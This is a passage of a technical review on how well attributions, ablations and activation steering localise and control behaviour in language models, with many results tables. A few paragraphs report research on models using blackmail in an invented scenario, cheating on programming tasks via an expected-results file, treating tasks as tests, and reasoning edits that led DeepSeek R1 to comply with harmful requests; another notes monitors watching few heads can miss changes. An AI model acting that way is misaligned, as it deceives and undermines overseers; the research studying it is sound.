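Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with rewrite scores for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation at layer 6 should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

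These figures left little for tracing to explain. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Nearly all edits therefore succeeded, and much of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Further tests by Hase and colleagues avoid this problem. They included erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, as in the tracing set-up. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

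They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. Tracing finds the layers that carry the information, which may not be the layers where an edit would override the rest.

### The same depth, very different control

More recent work found a similar gap for steering. Agarwal and colleagues studied wrong plus and minus signs in five models on two kinds of problem, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. For each error, they used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. In each of the ten combinations of model and problem, that layer was in the last quarter of the network for between 70% and 100% of the errors.

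They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most to the sign. This flipped between 4% and 93% of the signs in held-out errors where the model had written a minus, depending on the combination. Over the whole experiment, a random direction of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923. Phi-4's signs were the hardest to flip, although 97% to 100% of its errors peaked late. About 15 layers contribute to its signs, and on determinants the written sign led by a median of 17.8 logits.

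The paper concludes that localisation does not imply steerability, but this depends on how localisation is defined. The paper measures only how late the decision appears. All ten combinations score high on this measure, so it could hardly have predicted which models would resist steering. If localisation instead means that few layers produce the decision, Phi-4 is the least localised of the five models.

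Agarwal and colleagues propose that the kind of mechanism better predicts whether subtraction will work. It should be more effective on layers that always push towards a minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already selected. Their own data don't support this well. Llama-3.3-70B, the clearest amplifier, had the highest flip rate on integration (81%), while Qwen-2.5-72B, the clearest case of a fixed push, had a rate of 37%.

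The researchers also applied the same subtraction to correct solutions. The table gives the share of minus signs that flipped on determinants.

| Model | Solutions with a sign error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% |

In four of the five models, the subtraction harmed correct solutions more than it helped wrong ones. The same layers write both correct and incorrect signs, so the researchers had found where the model writes a sign but not what makes the sign wrong.

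### The best edit at other heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse: whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They re-examined Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the attention heads whose probes best separate true from false answers. As a control, they compared the 16 best heads in Alpaca-7B with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the original method's vectors, the selected heads did much better than the random ones.

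The comparison with random heads may not have been fair. The method takes its steering vectors from the same activations as its probes, so a head where true and false answers look alike will get a noisy vector. Steering the random heads may have failed because of these noisy vectors rather than because the heads were poor places to intervene.

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Each training example has a question with a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, and training minimises

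$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+)/\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)/\pi_0(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the edited one. With $\tau = 0.1$, one of the values they used, the target is 5, so training tries to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by $e^5$, or about 148. Because there is a target, training has no reason to push the odds further. The edit changes the residual stream $r$ after a layer's attention heads to

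$$r' = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $H$ is the chosen set of heads, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and $b_h$ is a trained vector that determines what the edit adds through that head. The edit's strength on each input depends on the trained vector $a$ and on $o$, which contains the outputs of all heads in the layer.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads did. But the random sets often did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless with the original vectors, so the selected heads' success is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of these matched the full training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

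Five of the 24 heads worked well enough, which suggests that roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would, with a 95% range of about 95 to 415. The other 19 did worse, so location matters to some extent. The edit's formula restricts where the edit writes but not what it reads, because $\langle a, o \rangle$ draws on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from a selected head in the same layer.

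If the goal is only to make a model more truthful, it helps that changes in so many places work. But this also makes watching 16 heads an unreliable way to monitor truthfulness, since a change elsewhere could make the model less truthful without showing up in those heads.

### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin of the right answer, but removing it causes later heads to add 1.5 more than usual. The margin then falls by only 0.5. Researchers described heads that compensate in this way, called "backup" heads, in GPT-2 Small in 2022. A year later, McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon the Hydra effect in work on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

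*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a component $u$ compensates for the loss of a set $S$ by comparing two ablated runs:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

In the second run, the researchers freeze $u$ so that it can't respond to the loss. If the margin $m$ then falls further, $u$ had been compensating. The paper's score for predicting which heads compensate correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 held-out tests across four types of attention head.

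When Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors, removing the sign direction from one layer at a time had almost no effect except at Llama's final amplifying layers. Removing it from five layers at once lowered the wrong sign's lead in Llama by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers, so testing layers one at a time would have missed most of the mechanism. In Phi-4, testing layers in groups didn't expose the mechanism either, since removing the direction from the 15 layers with the most credit lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits out of a median of 17.8.

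It is tempting to think of a backup as a spare part that switches on when the main part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied it along a scale $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ usually followed a straight line:

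$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal model, which counts against the verdict. When the core's signal disappears, it contributes +1. The component responds to the core in the same way in both runs, but someone who compares only the two totals would think it had changed to make up for the loss.

Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The responses were linear only for doses between −1 and 1. The researchers chose the components because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ elsewhere in the network.

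An ablation result can still be useful when the rest of the network compensates for the missing head. A developer who plans to delete that head, for example, needs to know the effect after compensation, which is what ablation measures. But a small effect doesn't prove that the head does little in the normal model.

### Interventions that change the mechanism

A model can also respond to an intervention by solving the problem another way. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote out 256 additions of three-digit numbers in the model's usual format, with steps such as 511 + 30 = 541. They then changed a digit in one of the numbers being added, for example 511 to 611, and checked whether the model's next sum changed to match.

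For the second of the three sums, the model followed the changed digit only 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced the attention heads to use patterns from unaltered additions, that rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other altered additions, the figure was 14.7%, so replacing the patterns was not enough by itself to produce the increase. The model seems to rely on the written number unless the number looks wrong, and then to draw its information from elsewhere. The 21.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

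This experiment altered text instead of ablating components, so it extends the idea of compensation but doesn't repeat the earlier tests. Most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern. The model can also do these additions without writing anything down, so on a harder problem it might have no other way to reach the answer.

A steering vector can also control a model's output while giving misleading evidence about how the model normally behaves. According to Kang and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a representation that normally has no influence can activate a dormant pathway and alter the output. Steering may work this way, and the risk should be greatest when the vector pushes activations well outside their usual range.

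### When choosing by causal effect pays off

The choice of component still matters. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used a causal test to separate two directions that were equally easy to read. Their models acted as office assistants with instructions such as "Ship the Sam draft now". Even when only one draft fitted the instruction, the models often asked which one the user meant. The study needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on such clear requests, and only five of thirteen candidate families qualified.

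Two probes on the activation just before the reply were almost perfectly accurate, one at predicting whether the model would ask a question and the other at detecting whether the request was ambiguous. Moving the activation along the first probe's direction stopped most of the needless questions, but moving it along the second's, towards "unambiguous", stopped at most 1 of 74 in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B. Trying to improve these two models' grasp of ambiguity would therefore have been the wrong way to stop their needless questions.

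The table gives the share of needless questions that became actions. The mild setting moves the activation to the average for cases where the model acts, and the strong setting moves it well past that average.

| Model | Chosen direction, strong | Chosen direction, mild | Random direction, mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0% |
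| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The researchers tested random directions only at the mild setting, where the procedure barely moves the activation along them. Those results can therefore be fairly compared with the middle column at best. Four of the models also needed the strong setting for most of their flips, which again raises the concern about unusual pathways. Phi-4 was the easiest model to steer here but the hardest in the study of sign errors, so a model's resistance to steering can vary.

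Even a causal test at the right layer doesn't guarantee the best direction. In Gemma, the researchers computed another direction from the difference between prompts telling the model always to ask and prompts telling it never to ask. At the mild setting, this direction stopped all 76 needless questions, compared with 9 for the probe's direction.

Zavattari and colleagues also tried to make the change permanent by training weights, either only in the layers where steering had worked or in all layers. To pass, a method had to at least halve the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in, while preserving the model's justified questions and general ability. In Qwen, training only the selected layers passed in all three repetitions, while training all layers failed each time because the model asked too few justified questions afterwards. Training only the selected layers failed in three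 other models, and in Phi-4 the result varied between repetitions. Outside Qwen, training all layers passed in 9 of 10 runs. The researchers wrote down two rules, one after the other, for predicting which models would suit training only the selected layers, and both failed on new models.

Generative Causal Mediation and COMPASS also choose heads by their effect, and did better than probe-based selection and random heads. Generative Causal Mediation's advantage was weaker with trained steering vectors, as one would expect from Wang and Veitch's results.

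### What an attribution must show first

Before an attribution guides an intervention, it should beat other locations that get the same effort. For a location $L$ and $K$ random locations $R_k$ of the same size, the advantage is

$$A(L) = \max_e F(e, L) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_e F(e, R_k)$$

where $F(e, L)$ is the result of edit $e$ at $L$ on held-out data. For the 16 heads that Wang and Veitch tested, $A$ was close to zero on truthful, informative answers, so the attribution had saved nobody any work. The measure $F$ has to include the correct answers that the edit breaks. Otherwise, subtracting the minus direction would look like a cure for sign errors.

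The evidence should also come from the kind of change the developer plans to make, because a component's response to removal may be a poor guide to its response to amplification. A small trial can provide such evidence. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, steered three small base models at a strength of 0.1 and used the response to predict the effects at 0.25 and 0.5. They measured changes in the margin for the target answer, related knowledge and unrelated abilities. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions for Qwen3-1.7B on 500 questions. The basic information covers the model's initial margins and the steering method, and the location measures include how well activations separate right from wrong statements.

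| Outcome at higher strength | Basic information | With location measures | With small trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer shifts | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Related knowledge suffers | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated abilities suffer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Target shifts without damage | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The trial added a great deal, unlike the location measures, which added almost nothing. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found may explain why. If the response is roughly proportional to the dose, a small dose is enough to estimate the slope.

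A good forecast doesn't make the steering effective. In the main study of 3,000 questions, the best directions shifted the target answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions, and steering did not reliably correct the answers the models wrote. Jing and colleagues also built a selector that used the forecasts to set the steering strength or skip steering. When the aim was to suppress an answer, damage to related knowledge was 1.8% with the selector and 6.0% with a fixed strength, and the selector skipped steering in 45% of cases. When the aim was to strengthen an answer, the selector did not clearly work better than not steering.

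## Whether steering holds across inputs and models, and against simpler methods

Most steering experiments so far used only a few models, often with settings tuned for each, so they don't show whether a method that works in one model will work in another, or whether it can do anything a well-written prompt can't. The results of larger comparisons from 2024 to 2026 are mostly discouraging on these questions.

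### Three methods in up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods whose inventors had each tried them on a handful of models, and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters:

- DoLa aims to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's predictions with those the logit lens gives at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown most in between.
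- A function vector is supposed to replace worked examples in a prompt. Researchers find the attention heads with the largest indirect effect on a task such as naming opposites, average each head's output over prompts with examples, and add the sum of these averages to the residual stream of a prompt without examples.
- A task vector has the same purpose but is simpler. It overwrites the residual stream at one layer with its state from a prompt that contains examples.

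DoLa is only a relative of steering, because it leaves the activations alone and changes the output. It scores each plausible token $t$ by

$$\log \frac{q_L(t)}{q_P(t)}$$

where $q_L$ is the final layer's probability and $q_P$ the earlier layer's. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, DoLa raised accuracy in two of ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. So 80% of the models gained nothing or got worse, even though the researchers reported the best of the settings they tried. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the correct continuation of a news text, the share was 70%.

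The original DoLa results came from the first Llama family, which also gained the most here. Part of that gain came from a scoring error that could favour answers of a particular length. When Da Silva and colleagues corrected this error, Llama 7B's improvement on a second TruthfulQA measure shrank from 23 points to 11. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the newer models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers revealed little about which answer was right.

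The researchers tested the other two methods on 11 word tasks, comparing each vector with a prompt containing five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector's accuracy exceeded a given fraction of the prompt's.

| Method | Over half | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
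| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered no more than half of the prompt's accuracy in 24% of the combinations, and task vectors in 31%. These figures make both methods look better than they are, because the researchers chose the settings using the same words they tested on. Function vectors are also based on the idea that a few heads carry the information about the task. But when Mistral-7B v0.3 was asked to name capital cities, the vector had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads.

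Nobody knows which property of a model makes it easy to steer. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so size may help. Training a model to follow instructions improved the results of function vectors on average and worsened those of task vectors. Comparing the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices revealed no pattern that explained the failures.

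### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector can also work on one input and fail on another in the same model. Tan and colleagues studied this in 2024 with vectors built from contrasting answers. They found that some concepts could not be steered at all, according to Da Silva and colleagues.

An average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. If the effect on the margin varies between inputs roughly as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that moves the wrong way is

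$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A vector that raises the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, still lowers it on 31% of inputs.

Ideally, a developer could predict such failures before steering anything. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a measure that Braun proposed in 2026. It projects the activations from the training examples onto the steering direction and computes a discriminability index, conventionally

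$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of examples with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma$ is the spread within each group. A high $d'$ means that the direction separates the two groups well.

However, good separation is not enough for control. The probes in Xun's experiments reached the equivalent of a $d'$ of at least about 3.3, assuming two normal distributions with equal spread, yet adding their directions usually had no detectable effect. A single $d'$ for each vector also can't show which inputs the vector will fail on. Small trials like those of Jing and colleagues are a more promising guide for individual questions.

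### The judgement or the letter?

Steering can have a consistent effect that isn't the intended one. If option C always stands for "expected", steering towards the judgement "expected" looks the same as steering towards the letter C. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two by keeping a steering vector fixed while changing what the letters stood for.

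Their main dataset, NormBank, labels a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to label such cases by answering A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They computed difference-of-means vectors between the labels, using the activations just before the answer. They then added these vectors at the same position in new cases, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the network.

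Take the vector from "taboo" to "expected", and let $\Delta s(X)$ be the change it makes to the log-probability of answer $X$. The two possible effects are

$$\text{letter effect} = \Delta s(\text{C}) - \Delta s(\text{A})$$

$$\text{label effect} = \Delta s(\text{letter now meaning expected}) - \Delta s(\text{letter now meaning taboo})$$

Under the original assignment of letters to answers, a vector that moves the judgement has the same effect as one that favours particular letters. If the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that moves the judgement should raise A relative to B, while one that favours particular letters should still raise C relative to A. The table averages the results over the four models and all three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

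| A | B | C | Letter effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other by about 100. The letter effect persisted under every reassignment, while the label effect shrank each time. The vector made the intended judgement less likely under two assignments.

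The six rows also allow a rough estimate of how much of the vector's original effect came from an answer's letter and how much from the meaning of its label, assuming the two effects add. Each label is paired with each letter equally often across the six assignments, so averaging by letter cancels the effect of the labels, and averaging by label cancels the effect of the letters. The averages are 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for labels. Their sum is 4.62, almost exactly the original 4.63, so the assumption fits well. By this estimate, about 78% of the apparent success was a preference for a letter and 22% was a change of judgement.

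The balance between the label and letter effects differs between models. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, the label effect was larger than the letter effect in Qwen2.5-7B (2.20 against 1.55) but smaller in Mistral-7B (0.35 against 2.02). The balance also depends on depth. With vectors of equal length, the label effect was larger halfway through the network, and the letter effect was larger in the later layers. A component with only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

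On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was again larger on average than the label effect under all five reassignments, though not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the label effect was larger under all five. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the result depends on the task. But they steered three of the four models at a middle layer in this test, and middle layers favoured the label on NormBank too, so the difference may come from the layer.

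The NormBank test is also a worst case, because each letter always stood for the same label in the examples used to build the vectors. Shuffling the letters while building a vector should cancel out most of the preference for a letter. The results are therefore a strong argument against building and testing a vector with one fixed answer key, but a weaker argument against the idea that steering can change a judgement.

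A steering vector can also affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. Gao and colleagues tested three published vectors on two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the matching multiple-choice option but did not increase refusal in written replies. The sycophancy vector lowered the score of the matching option by 0.48 but raised the sycophancy of written replies by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. Only the hallucination vector increased the behaviour it targeted in both tests.

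### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark on which prompting beat every steering method, asks for a concept such as baseball to appear in replies to unrelated requests. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply about baseball that ignores the request therefore earns nothing. Prompting was also ahead of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and SAE features were far behind both.

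*Steering LLMs?* attributes part of the weak SAE result in AxBench to bad labels. AxBench relied on feature descriptions written by a language model. The newer study matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE features then came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

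This comparison favours SAE features in one respect, because it starts from concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature. A user normally starts with a concept and may find no feature for it. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests some of the concepts were easier. The study describes feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and added tests of knowledge, maths, bias and safety. A recent method called A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on AxBench's overall score but caused more side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects, averaged over eleven kinds.

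They also applied methods trained and tuned on English to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows five of the 13 methods they report for the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
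|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering usually still produced the concept in other languages, though FLAS, which uses a separate network to generate its interventions, lost more than half of its effect. For 11 of the 13 methods, steering reduced the relevance of the responses more in the other languages than in English. Checking only whether the concept appeared would not reveal this.

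The difference of means, which produced most of the vectors in the earlier experiments, did badly. Even in English, it gained little, and relevance and fluency each fell by almost as much. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Yang and colleagues steered every single-layer method at layer 20 to match three methods that other researchers had trained there, and a different layer might suit a difference of means better.

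Prompting also leads in tests closer to practical use. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that prompting beat every steering method they report, in all three models tested, both at following instructions, such as writing only in lower case, and at completing follow-up steps with tools. For Qwen3-8B, including the follow-up steps changed which method ranked first on one task. When the model had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline, it scored 42.0% with a steering vector and 40.5% with a prompt. On the follow-up, it scored 16.3% with the vector and 24.5% with the prompt.

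### Inserting text into the chain of thought

A model may drift far from its prompt after several thousand tokens of reasoning. In experiments from 2026, researchers instead edited the chain of thought while reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek R1, were writing it. Their aims included making R1 less likely to use blackmail in an invented scenario and stopping another model from treating a task as a test. They compared replacing a telltale phrase with a prepared sentence, inserting such a sentence at random points, and making the model rewrite a passage until the phrase disappeared.

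Random insertion generally worked best. Replacement was competitive only for cheating on programming tasks, where phrases such as the name of the file with the expected results may be better warning signs. Rewriting had almost no effect on the model, because its reasoning reached the same plan in other words. Insertion also improved on a prompt the researchers had optimised for the purpose. It made R1 comply with harmful requests only when they also changed the prompt, because R1 otherwise refused almost at once and left little reasoning to edit.

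Random timing worked well for inserted text, although timing mattered a lot in the work on removing attention heads. A likely reason is that inserted text stays in the context, where it can affect every later token, while zeroing a head for one token affects mainly that token. These experiments did not include activation steering, so they don't show whether it works better than inserting text. In the closest comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, an inserted sentence was better than steering at ending the reasoning.

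### Strength against coherence

Stronger steering makes the target behaviour more common but eventually ruins the text. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured this trade-off in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models towards ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts, and counted a success if the topic appeared in a reply of 30 tokens. To compare different methods, they expressed the strength as the relative size of the change to an activation:

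$$r = \frac{|h' - h|}{|h|}$$

As $r$ increased, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The two best methods used the logit lens, or a trained version of it, to push activations towards the topic's tokens. They succeeded in about 50% and 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Ordinary steering vectors, probes and SAE features had much worse trade-offs between success and coherence. Prompting beat all of these methods in the three models that could follow a prompt.

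Each row pairs a published Gemma-2-2B output for "yoga" at the best steering strength with one at the highest strength tested.

| Method | Best strength ($r$) | Coherence | Highest strength ($r$) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.6 | 7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.3 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| SAE feature | 0.9 | 6 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Steering vector | 0.6 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Probe direction | 0.7 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |

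These are single outputs, not averages, but the logit lens example shows how abruptly the quality of a reply can drop. The steering vector's unchanged score is misleading, because the second output ends by repeating the word "initially". The judge model evidently did not always penalise repetition much, so the measured curves may understate the damage.

A simple calculation explains the general shape. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the original activation. The normalisation before the next block then shrinks the original content to a fraction

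$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

of its usual strength. That leaves 86% at $r = 0.6$ and 61% at $r = 1.3$. The probability of the target can't exceed 1, so beyond some point extra strength adds little to the effect but continues to crowd out everything else.

Steering can also have helpful side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. A vector for one concept evidently contains parts of others, and some of these help.

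### Where steering still has an advantage

Developers can continuously adjust the strength of a steering vector, but not that of a prompt. Yang and colleagues consider this the main remaining appeal of steering, because methods such as A-PSR can make a model express a concept more strongly than their prompts did, though with side effects. But their prompts were short, and more insistent ones might have had a stronger effect.

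Steering also works on models that can't follow instructions. Bhalla and colleagues could steer GPT-2 Small but not prompt it, because it never learned to follow instructions. A more useful example is the base models that Venhoff and colleagues steered into reasoning. A vector can also act on one particular token, and Cheng and colleagues used this to block an immediate "Wait".

A prompt may distort an audit. Telling a model that it is not being tested brings up the subject of tests and may make it more suspicious. With steering, Anthropic's researchers could suppress this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without adding text to the conversation.

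Unlike prompting, steering is also an experiment on the model's internals. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label describes something the feature can cause, as well as the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* presents such experiments as a better use for SAE features than controlling models in production.
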